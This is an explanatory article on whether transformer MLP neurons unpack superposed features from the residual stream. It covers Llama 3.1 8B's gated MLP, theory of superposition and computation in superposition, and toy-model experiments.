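# Do MLP Neurons Unpack the Residual Stream into Interpretable Features?

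## What the hypothesis claims

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. For each token it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream.

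Much of the processing of that vector happens in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An MLP layer turns the token's vector into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in it, and projects the result back to the original length. The numbers in the longer vector are the activations of the layer's neurons.

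Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want to know what MLP neurons represent. The hypothesis is that the residual stream is a compressed sum of many features, meaning properties such as the text being in French, and that the MLP layer's expansion separates some of them. An observer can then find those features in single neurons, or in ranges of one neuron's activation. If that is right, much of what a model computes can be read from activations it already produces. No single paper introduced the hypothesis. Its parts come from separate lines of work, and evidence for one part often does not settle the others.

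### One token's vector through a block

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it as a standard dense transformer, in which every token passes through all the weights. A copy of its configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer.

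The residual stream, r, is a vector that starts as the token's embedding, which is 4,096 learned numbers. It then goes through 32 blocks, each of which starts with attention. Attention gathers information from the vectors of this token and earlier ones and produces a vector a, also of 4,096 numbers, which the model adds to r. In "Paris is the capital of", information about Paris can reach the vector for "of" only through attention.

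The MLP layer works on each token alone. The model first rescales r + a to a standard size, a step known as normalisation. Call the rescaled vector x. In a plain MLP the remaining steps are, leaving out constant terms:

h = σ(Ux)

m = Dh

U is the up-projection, a matrix with one row per neuron. The function σ acts on each number separately and may be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a smoother function such as GELU. The result, h, holds the neuron activations. D is the down-projection, which maps h back to 4,096 numbers, and the model adds these to the stream. The block has now turned r into r + a + m.

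Each neuron corresponds to one row of U and one column of D. The row is the neuron's reading direction, and the more closely x points in that direction, the larger the neuron's input. The column is its writing direction, and m is the sum of all the columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. "Read" and "write" are the field's usual words for these multiplications.

Llama has a gated MLP, which takes two readings of x for each neuron. Shazeer proposed designs of this type in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). In the version that Llama uses,

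h = SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux

m = Dh

where G is a second matrix, the gate projection, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves strongly positive ones almost unchanged. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this variant, SwiGLU, the most widely used in recent language models.

Gating changes what it means for a neuron to be active, because a gated neuron can have a large activation of either sign, while a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative. If the gate reading is 3 and the other reading is −2, the activation is about −5.7. A large negative activation like this writes the reverse of the neuron's writing direction. If the gate reading drops to −3 while the other stays at −2, the activation is only about 0.3.

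Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 3.5 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and the model has 458,752 MLP neurons in all. By the halfway point, 16 layers with 229,376 neurons have written into the same 4,096 dimensions, or 56 neurons per dimension. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues calculated a ratio of 100 halfway through a 50-layer model with four times as many neurons per layer as stream dimensions. They called the stream a bottleneck and inferred that its contents must overlap.

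### The terms

A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents and uses. The definition includes use because an observer can sometimes detect a property in a model's activations that the model does nothing with. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on six levels. The lowest requires only that some decoder can detect a trace of the property. The highest requires an account that predicts the model's behaviour in cases the account was not fitted to.

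In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three other definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind, though they admitted that it was slightly circular. It would be a poor choice for judging the present hypothesis because it defines features by their link to neurons.

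A feature has a direction if the model represents it by adding a multiple of a fixed vector to the activation vector. The standard example is gender in word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". If every feature works like this, an activation vector is a weighted sum, f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each w is a feature's direction and each f is that feature's strength on the current token.

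A basis is a set of axes for describing vectors, such as the 4,096 coordinates of Llama's residual stream. It is privileged if the architecture or the training treats those axes differently from other directions. The MLP's nonlinearity makes the neuron basis privileged because it acts on each neuron separately. The architecture does not privilege a basis in the residual stream, since one could rotate the stream and the matrices around it without changing what the model computes. A feature is basis-aligned if it lies along a single axis. For example, a French feature is basis-aligned if it raises only one neuron, and partially aligned if it raises a handful.

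Superposition means that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. For example, three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, are in superposition. Reading along one feature's direction then also picks up some of the others, which is called interference. Interference does little harm when features are sparse (absent from most inputs), because overlapping features then seldom appear together. The overlaps can also be small. With 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, a lower bound cited by Shi and colleagues requires only that some pair have a cosine similarity of at least about 0.015 in absolute value, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel.

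A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties, such as legal citations and recipes. Superposition can produce such neurons, but so can rotating the feature directions. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and reversing the rotation fully recovers the two features. Polysemantic neurons by themselves are therefore weak evidence of superposition.

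A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train on another network's activations. It rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. An SAE eight times as wide as Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 32,768 units, one of which might become active only on French text. A transcoder also has a wide, sparse hidden layer, but it learns to predict the MLP's output m from the MLP's input x. One of its units might detect the name of a city and write the direction for the state that the city is in.

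Papers differ in what they call a neuron. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues hold that it makes no sense to look at the "neurons" of the residual stream, since its axes have no special standing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use "neuron basis" more broadly, for the coordinates of the stream and of the MLP output m as well as those of h. In Llama 3.1 8B, m has 4,096 coordinates and h has 14,336. The down-projection mixes the neurons together to produce m, so a result about m's coordinates doesn't test whether the neurons carry features. Training may also give the stream's coordinates some significance, though this would not make them MLP neurons. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this effect to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

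### Four separate claims

The hypothesis contains four claims:

1. The residual stream is a compressed sum of more features than it has dimensions.
2. The MLP layer separates some of these features.
3. The separated features are basis-aligned, so that single neurons carry them.
4. Intervals of one neuron's activation go with particular concepts.

These claims are easy to confuse, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a one-dimensional residual stream has to hold two features, French and computer code, which rarely occur together. The model stores French as +1 and code as −1, as in a worked example from Shi and colleagues. The table shows the stream's value r and the activations of four possible ReLU neurons, which form two alternative MLP layers, A and B.

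| Text contains | r | A1: ReLU(r) | A2: ReLU(−r) | B1: ReLU(r + 0.5) | B2: ReLU(0.5 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| French | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| code | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In layer A, one neuron responds only to French and the other only to code. In layer B, both neurons change whenever either feature appears alone. A weighted sum of the two (4/3 of B1 plus 2/3 of B2, minus 1) still recovers French, since it equals 1 for French and 0 for code or for neither. No multiple of r plus a constant gives those values. Layer B therefore separates the features without aligning them to neurons. Both layers fail on a text that contains French and code together, because the two cancel in the stream before they reach the MLP.

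If the stream is compressed, researchers should be able to find more than 4,096 directions in Llama's stream that each carry something the model uses. Readings along those directions should show small false signals from other features. These predictions concern only what the stream holds at one point in the network. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University website, warns that although layers add vectors to the stream, adding another vector also changes what later layers compute, so its effect may not carry through unchanged. Even if the stream is compressed, the MLP's neurons could read mixtures of features and write other mixtures without ever separating the features.

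Separation implies that a feature is easier to recover from h than from x with the same type of readout, such as a weighted sum. Any such gain has to come from the nonlinearity, because each of the 14,336 numbers in Ux is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in x, and a weighted sum of Ux is therefore also a weighted sum of x. One layer also cannot give every feature its own neuron if the stream holds, say, 100,000 features. Different layers might unpack different features, which is why the claim is limited to some features.

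Alignment is more demanding. A single neuron should track its feature about as well as the best weighted sum over the whole layer does, and changing that neuron should alter the model's use of the feature and little else. Neurons should also match features more often than random directions in the same space do. According to Elhage, Hume and colleagues, the privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons, but superposition, which can occur among neurons as well as in the stream, makes this less likely.

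A neuron can be perfectly aligned and still have no meaningful intervals. For example, an activation of 1 might go with text that is probably French and an activation of 5 with text that is certainly French, with no boundary between them. The interval claim requires that texts within one band of activation share a concept, that a neighbouring band goes with a different concept, and that the boundaries hold on new text. It does not require alignment. Neuron B1 in the table responds to both features, but its activation still distinguishes them because it is 0 for code and 1.5 for French.

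Finding such bands does not show that the model uses them. A neuron writes along the same direction at every activation, by a larger or smaller amount, or in reverse if the activation is negative. If the model uses the bands, later layers must distinguish them by that amount or with the help of other neurons. Bands that no later layer distinguishes would be irrelevant to what the model does, even if they described the neuron correctly.

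### The rival view

Arora and colleagues, who argue for neurons, describe the opposite view as the general belief in the field. On that view, a feature is typically a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. The argument is that if a model tracks more features than an MLP layer has neurons, h is in superposition as well, and the expansion from 4,096 to 14,336 dimensions reduces the superposition without eliminating it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes a trained network as the compressed version of a larger one in which every neuron stands for one concept. Researchers would like to read the neurons of that hypothetical larger network, so they approximate them by training a dictionary (an SAE or a transcoder) with more units than the layer has neurons.

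Critics of the hypothesis accept that the stream is compressed, and they can accept that MLP layers do some separating, but they doubt that the resulting features align with individual neurons. They expect most neurons to be polysemantic, dictionary units to have simpler descriptions, and a given behaviour to depend on fewer dictionary units than neurons. The disagreement is over how much of a model's computation can be understood through each set of units, so a few neurons that match features perfectly, or a few that are messy, would not settle it.

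Dictionaries need a separate training run, reconstruct the activations only approximately, and can split one feature among several units. Arora and colleagues give these drawbacks as reasons to return to the neurons, which are part of the model and leave no reconstruction error. An advocate of dictionaries can answer that an exact account is of little use if nobody can interpret its units. Size also complicates the comparison, because a dictionary of 32,768 units has more than twice as many chances to match a given feature as a layer of 14,336 neurons.

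## Theory: how a wide layer could separate overlapping features

The dispute over neurons versus dictionaries depends partly on what an MLP layer can do with a residual stream full of overlapping features. We can work out much of that in theory, before looking inside any trained model.

### Why the stream should be crowded

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel between earlier and later neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 229,376 neurons in the first half of its layers and the same number in the second. Leaving aside attention and the layers in between, the strength of the connection from an early neuron to a later one is the dot product of the early neuron's writing direction and the later neuron's reading direction. Counting one reading direction per neuron, these directions contain about 1.9 billion weights. They determine about 53 billion connections,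 so training cannot set each connection independently. Many connections must be by-products of others, and those that serve no purpose are interference.

This bandwidth argument is a reason to expect overlap, but it can't be used to estimate how much, because several neurons can write the same thing and so the number of neurons is not a count of features. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that token embeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other layers. They also saw hints that some neurons clear space by writing roughly the reverse of the direction they read, which removes what they detect.

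### Why expansion alone separates nothing

The up-projection alone cannot separate features, since any weighted sum of the coordinates of Ux is also a weighted sum of the coordinates of x. Ux has 14,336 coordinates, but all its possible values lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions.

To see what the nonlinearity adds, suppose that a two-dimensional residual stream holds three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, and that three ReLU neurons each read along one feature's direction.

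| Features present | Readings Ux | Activations h |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings in every row add up to zero, because three readings of a two-dimensional vector cannot vary independently. When A occurs alone, ReLU removes the two false readings of −0.5, leaving only A's neuron active. The activations then add up to 1, so h is no longer in the flat slice. This separation works only if the features are sparse. When A and B occur together, their neurons activate at half strength, and when all three features occur, every activation is zero.

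Shi and colleagues report that when two features share one dimension, as French and code do in the earlier example, every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU readout, the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become sparser.

The down-projection D then compresses h from 14,336 numbers to 4,096, so at least 10,240 independent directions in h have no effect on the stream. In the three-feature example, D would write the same three directions back into the same plane, again at 120 degrees. The layer may have removed some interference or computed something new, but the features it separated overlap again in the stream, and the next MLP layer has to separate them again. Anyone looking for separated features therefore has to look at h.

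A layer also does not need to separate every feature. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note that information can bypass the MLP activations through the residual stream. There is no obvious reason for a layer to have a neuron for a feature it does not use in its computation.

### How much interference one neuron can filter out

In a realistic residual stream, many features are present at once, and their directions are less neatly arranged than in the plane. A simple calculation shows when a single neuron can still pick out its feature.

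Take a neuron whose reading direction is the unit vector of one feature. Suppose that this feature is absent and that k others are present, each at strength 1 and each along a random unit vector in d dimensions. The dot product of two random unit vectors has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The neuron's reading is a sum of k such numbers. Their variances add, so the reading is noise with a standard deviation of

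√(k/d)

If the feature is present, the reading is 1 plus that noise. A sensible threshold is 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1. A ReLU neuron can implement it with a constant term of −0.5. For large k, the noise is close to normally distributed, and a false alarm occurs when the noise alone exceeds 0.5. The table gives the results for d = 4,096 and a layer of 14,336 neurons whose features are all absent.

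| Other features present (k) | Standard deviation of noise | Chance of a false alarm per neuron | Expected false alarms in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.0003% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% | 10 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2% | 170 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5.5% | 786 |

By symmetry, the second-to-last column also gives the chance that a neuron misses a feature that is present. Raising the number of features present at once from 50 to 400 increases the noise less than threefold, but it takes the layer from almost no errors to hundreds on every token. The noise depends on this number, not on the total number of features the model can represent.

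That number cannot be derived from the architecture. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined two transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B that have slightly more than 50 active units per token on average. But these transcoders keep only the strongest units, up to a limit chosen for training, so the figure mostly reflects that design decision.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

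- **Equal strengths.** In general, the variance of the noise is the sum of the squared strengths divided by d. One feature at strength 10 therefore contributes as much noise as 100 features at strength 1.
- **Random directions.** Training could do better than chance by placing features that often occur together at right angles. It could also do worse, for example if related features have similar directions and tend to appear in the same text.
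- **A fixed scale.** Normalisation multiplies signal and noise by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. But the factor depends on everything else in the stream, and a constant threshold will not sit exactly halfway for every token.

With k features present, the noise grows in proportion to √k for typical combinations, but in proportion to k for an unlucky combination whose overlaps all have the same sign. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout needs a width nearly quadratic in k if it has to work for every combination. Ignoring constants, that means about 2,500 dimensions for 50 features and 160,000 for 400. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of a vector can succeed with a width proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. An MLP layer cannot carry out a long search like this because it only computes weighted sums and applies one nonlinearity.

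### Why the neuron axes matter

So far we have assumed that each feature has its own neuron. The usual argument that training should produce something like this starts from a symmetry of the residual stream.

Let Q be a rotation of the 4,096-dimensional space. Multiply everything that the model writes to the stream by Q, and adjust every matrix that reads from it by the inverse rotation. The MLP's readings are then

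(UQ⁻¹)(Qx) = Ux

exactly as before, and the rotated model makes the same predictions. Normalisation by length does not interfere, because rotation leaves lengths unchanged, although one first has to move any learned factors for individual coordinates into the reading matrices. Trained models depart from this ideal to some extent, as Anthropic found.

The same trick fails on h. Suppose two ReLU neurons have inputs of 1 and −1, so their activations are 1 and 0. If we instead rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, apply ReLU and rotate the result back, we get a different answer. The rotated inputs are 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither is negative, so rotating back gives 1 and −1. Reordering the neurons in a ReLU layer, or doubling one neuron's input and halving its output, doesn't change what the layer computes, but a general rotation does.

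The layer can therefore set numbers to zero only along the neuron axes, which favors features that line up with one of them. If a neuron responds equally to French and recipes, any threshold low enough to let French through also lets recipes through, and later layers cannot distinguish the two from this neuron alone. A neuron that responds only to French avoids this problem.

But other neurons can resolve the ambiguity. If a second neuron responds to French text and legal citations, and a third responds to recipes and legal citations, the three neurons together identify which feature is present, as long as only one is. The rotation argument shows that the neuron axes affect the computation, but not how many features use each axis.

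Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave three reasons for optimism about MLP neurons: the layer has a nonlinearity, it is wider than the residual stream, and information can bypass it. In practice they had little success, and found it much harder to form hypotheses about these neurons. The exception was neurons about 5 per cent of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

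### The two directions of a gated neuron

Llama's neurons are gated, so each of them reads the stream along two directions. Call the neuron's row of the gate projection G₁ and its row of the up-projection U₁, and call the corresponding readings g and u. The activation is SiLU(g) times u. If g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to g·u, and

g·u = ((u + g)² − (u − g)²) / 4

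The sum u + g is a reading of x along U₁ + G₁, and the difference u − g is a reading along U₁ − G₁. So the neuron's activation is approximately a difference between two squared readings.

Suppose that g is positive. If u is also positive, (u + g)² is larger than (u − g)², so the activation is positive, and it grows as x moves along U₁ + G₁. If u is negative, (u − g)² is larger and the activation is negative. Since u − g is also negative, x points towards G₁ − U₁ rather than U₁ − G₁.

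Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the same pair of directions from the gradient of the activation, which for large g is close to u·G₁ + g·U₁. This is a multiple of U₁ + G₁ if u = g, and of U₁ − G₁ if u = −g. They name U₁ − G₁ as the direction for negative activations. That sign is correct for the gradient, but the gradient points towards higher values, so moving along G₁ − U₁ is what makes a negative activation stronger. In the earlier example, a gate reading of 3 and another reading of −2 gave an activation of −5.7. If U₁ and G₁ are perpendicular unit vectors, adding 0.1 times G₁ − U₁ to x changes the readings to 3.1 and −2.1 and the activation to −6.2. Adding 0.1 times U₁ − G₁ instead gives −5.2.

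A gated neuron can therefore serve two features, one for each sign, so a layer of Llama 3.1 8B could serve 28,672 features this way. The two features have to share one column of the down-projection, though, which the neuron writes with opposite signs. Which feature counts as positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both U₁ and the writing direction leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*).

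Shabalin and Piotrowski also report that the two directions, U₁ + G₁ and U₁ − G₁, are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of these directions is |U₁|² − |G₁|², which is zero if the two rows have equal lengths, whatever the angle between the rows. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead attribute the result to the near-right angle between U₁ and G₁, but a right angle there makes the sum and the difference equally long, so that neither sign is much easier to trigger than the other.

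Treating each sign as a single direction is an approximation that requires g and u to be of similar size. A gate reading of g = 6 with u = 1 gives almost the same activation as g = 2 with u = 3.4, although x leans towards G₁ in the first case and towards U₁ in the second. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 300 neurons from three layers of Google's open model Gemma 3 4B and found that the average direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction. They also found that strong activations were positive and negative about equally often, and that negative gate readings were uncommon in most neurons. But Gerstner and Schütze found some neurons for which slightly negative gate readings mattered. SiLU is slightly negative for those readings, which reverses the sign of the activation.

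Multiplying two readings also dampens interference without any constant term. If both readings are 1, the activation is 0.73, and if both are 0.1, it is about 0.005, so an input ten times weaker produces an activation about 140 times weaker. This helps isolate a feature only if both rows respond to it. Gerstner and Schütze found many such neurons, whose two rows are nearly perpendicular but seem to stand for the same concept, which they call double checking.

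### Codes in which features share neurons

Everything so far is compatible with one feature per neuron, or two if the neuron is gated. The main theoretical objection comes from the rival view that features share neurons, which would let a layer compute many more features than it has neurons.

The standard example uses the logical operation AND. Suppose a layer receives yes-or-no features, such as "the text is in French" and "the sentence is a question", and must compute for later layers whether both features in each pair are present. One neuron can do this for one pair. If b₁ and b₂ are 1 for present and 0 for absent, then ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1) is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. This neuron is perfectly monosemantic, but the method needs one neuron per pair, and 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs.

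Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found an arrangement that needs far fewer neurons. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each feature and a constant term of −1. The neuron outputs zero unless at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether two particular features are both present, they average the activations of all the neurons connected to both. *Compressed Computation* (2025) attributes the reduction in neurons to the fact that few features are present at once, which allows the same weights to be reused for unrelated calculations.

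Suppose a plain ReLU layer has 14,336 neurons and 1,000 input features that arrive without interference, and each neuron has a one-in-twenty chance of being connected to each feature. A neuron then reads about 50 features, and each pair of features shares about 36 neurons. Suppose also that four features are present. If both members of a pair are present, the average activation over their shared neurons is about 1.1, slightly above 1 because the other two features sometimes add to it. If only one member is present, the average is about 0.15, typically varying by about 0.06 from pair to pair. If neither is present, it is about 0.01. A cut-off of 0.5 separates the first case from the others well, so the layer computes about 35 pairwise ANDs per neuron.

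Nobody could identify these ANDs by looking at single neurons. Each neuron responds to any of about 1,225 pairs drawn from its 50 features, so its strongest activations would come from texts with no common theme. Deleting one neuron would weaken each of those ANDs by only about 3 per cent. For a layer of this type, the hypothesis would be right that the MLP separates features but wrong that single neurons carry them.

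Hänni and colleagues count a feature as represented only if some weighted sum of the activations comes within a small error ε of the feature's true value on every allowed input. A looser standard requires only that some threshold on a weighted sum separates the inputs with the feature from those without it. They show that the looser standard is not enough for further computation, because the gap between the two groups can be too narrow for another MLP layer to combine the feature with others.

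They prove in their first theorem that the number of neurons needed to compute all pairwise ANDs grows only as a power of the logarithm of m, the number of input features. If the inputs are in superposition, as they would be in a residual stream with more features than dimensions, the number grows roughly as √m. Their abstract gives the larger rate of m^(2/3), which matches their theorem for networks with many layers.

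Networks with many layers need error correction because a small error in one layer's output becomes interference in the next layer's input, and after enough layers the signal could disappear. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the computing layers with error-correction layers, which take in superposed features and return them with less interference. A network of width d can then imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, a network of width 4,096 could handle 262,144 features, 64 times its number of neurons per layer. An error-correction layer therefore reduces interference between features without giving each one its own neuron.

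In a follow-up experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel, small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI language model, made little difference to its output. Hänni and colleagues cite this as weak evidence that real models correct errors.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough MLP layer with random weights represents every pairwise AND. An untrained layer could therefore make these combinations easier to recover from h than from x, so testing whether a model has learned to separate them requires a random layer as a control. Hänni and colleagues warn that a readout can detect concepts the model never uses, and they extend the warning to features that SAEs find.

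### When sharing beats one neuron per feature

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on this sharing. For a broad class of problems that includes pairwise logical operations, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Storing features without computing on them takes far fewer neurons, and the number can be as low as the logarithm of the number of features. For a layer of 14,336 neurons, n²/log n is in the tens of millions, although the result leaves a constant factor open. With one neuron per feature, the layer would compute only 14,336 features, a tiny part of that capacity.

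Adler and Shavit also give constructions that come close to their limit, well above the d^1.5 of Hänni and colleagues. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the difference to how the networks handle errors. Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after each stage, which resets the values, while Hänni and colleagues keep approximate values that a linear readout can recover. Adler and Shavit later worked with Dan Alistarh on a scheme called feature channel coding (2025). Shabalin and Piotrowski describe it as formalizing, in small logical networks, the idea that polysemantic neurons are combinations of underlying features.

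Sharing neurons between features has no advantage if a layer has enough neurons for every feature it needs to compute. A layer with 14,336 neurons can give each of 10,000 features its own neuron, and sharing would only add interference. Sharing can help when there are more features than neurons, but whether it does depends on how sparse the features are. In the example with 1,000 input features, raising the number present from four to 20 raises the false reading for a pair with one member present from 0.15 to 0.95, so the cut-off of 0.5 no longer works.

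In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, the number of neurons grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error, so halving the error takes four times as many neurons. Giving a feature its own neuron avoids this growth, although that neuron still picks up interference from the residual stream. If some features matter more than others, it may be best to use dedicated neurons for features where errors do more harm and shared codes for the rest. Hänni and colleagues treat all features as equally important, so their results do not show which features should get dedicated neurons.

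Their guarantees are also poor guides to layers of realistic size. The first theorem requires a number of neurons proportional to (log m)⁸/ε². With m = 1,000 features, an error ε of 0.1, natural logarithms and a constant factor of 1, that is more than 500 million neurons, about a thousand times as many as one neuron per pair. The example above uses only 14,336 because it allows a somewhat larger error and only has to work well on typical inputs, while the theorem has to cover every allowed input. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold for large sizes and yes-or-no features, and that real networks may also use graded features or features that are present most of the time.

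Both arrangements are therefore possible in principle. Which one a layer uses depends mainly on how many features it computes and how many are present at once, and theory does not determine either number. It also depends on whether training can find a shared code. An earlier toy model seemed to have found one but turned out not to have. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that a small trained network did find one.

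## Experiments with small and specially trained models

Only experiments can show whether training produces dedicated neurons or shared codes. Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare with its neurons, so some researchers have trained small networks on artificial data whose features they chose. Others have changed the design of language models to make neurons more likely to align with features.

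### Storing features in too few dimensions

For *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features and then rebuild it. Each input x lists the strengths of n features. A strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into m numbers, with m smaller than n:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

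Each column of W is one feature's direction, and b holds constant terms. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature's error multiplied by an importance the researchers set. No nonlinearity acts on h, so h is more like the residual stream than like an MLP layer.

When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number it stores depends on how often the features occur. If every feature is always present, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and ignores the rest. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, it stores four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it arranges all five as a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, a network never does better by storing more features than it has dimensions.

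The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or store them as +1 and −1, like French and code in the earlier example. Let p be the chance that a feature is present. Give one feature an importance of 1 and the other an importance of I, which is at most 1. The expected errors are then:

- I(p/3 − p²/4) if the network drops the less important feature and always guesses its average
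- (1 + I)p²/6 if the two features share the dimension

Sharing causes errors only when both features are present, so its expected error shrinks with p². Sharing is better when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 57 per cent for two equally important features and 16 per cent if one is a tenth as important as the other. The best solution switches abruptly at this threshold, and Elhage and colleagues found a similarly sharp boundary in trained networks.

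They also trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always appeared together. The network represented the features within a set at right angles to one another and let the two sets overlap. Training can therefore produce directions that interfere less than the random ones assumed in the noise calculation above.

The amount of overlap between features depends on how a model is trained as well as on the data. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes toy models with 1,000 features in which more frequent features tended to be better represented. Changing the weight decay, a training setting that usually penalises large weights, changed the degree of superposition.

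### Adding neurons that have work to do

To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to h as well, which makes its axes privileged. They used ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. For each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

| Chance that a feature is present | Neurons with one feature each | Other neurons |
|---|---|---|
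| 50% or more | 5 | none |
| about 20–50% | 3 | 2 neurons share 3 features |
| 15% | 2 | 3 neurons share 5 features |
| 12% | 1 | 4 neurons share 6 features |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5 neurons share 8 features |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 neurons share 10 features |

In the last row, each feature has its own pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. Even when features share neurons, each feature usually corresponds to a small set of them rather than to an arbitrary direction.

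However, this network doesn't need its hidden ReLU. If the hidden layer includes constant terms, training makes them positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires a nonlinearity, with feature strengths now between −1 and 1. Two neurons can do this for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

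With 100 features and 40 neurons, only 20 features can have their own pair of neurons. All neurons were monosemantic when features were present at least 30 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, at 1 per cent many more were polysemantic, and at 0.1 per cent every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic while others responded to mixtures of features.

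Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Suppose a neuron reads feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −0.5. B alone can raise the activation to at most 0.5, so any higher activation requires A, while a lower one could come from either. Anyone who looked only at the neuron's strongest activations would conclude that it was monosemantic. The example also partly supports the interval claim, since the upper range corresponds to one feature, but the lower range is ambiguous.

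These networks test alignment but not separation, because their hidden layers receive each feature as a separate number, with no interference to remove. The hidden layers also have fewer neurons than there are features, so the results carry over to a transformer only if its MLP layers compute more features than they have neurons. Nobody knows whether this is true of real models.

### Sharing by accident

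Training may not give each feature its own neuron, even when a layer has enough neurons for all its features. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks in which every feature could have had its own perpendicular direction. As Shi and colleagues explain, the random weights at the start of training can steer several features towards the same neuron. Noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activations, can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues proved this for simplified networks and observed it in trained ones.

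*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes the collisions as affecting a constant fraction of features, even when neurons outnumber features. As a rough illustration, if each of 10,000 features settled on one of 14,336 neurons at random, about half would share a neuron with at least one other feature. With 1,000 features, about 7 per cent would. Training could undo some of these collisions.

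Because features can share a neuron by accident, critics of the hypothesis cannot infer from polysemantic neurons that a layer has too few neurons for its features, and supporters cannot assume that a layer with enough neurons has features that align with individual ones. Adding neurons relieves a shortage but may leave many accidental collisions in place.

### An activation function that favours single neurons

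Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to produce alignment in full language models. They replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns the layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. The layer then multiplies each neuron's input by its share. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a signal on one neuron barely changes. But (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so a signal spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size.

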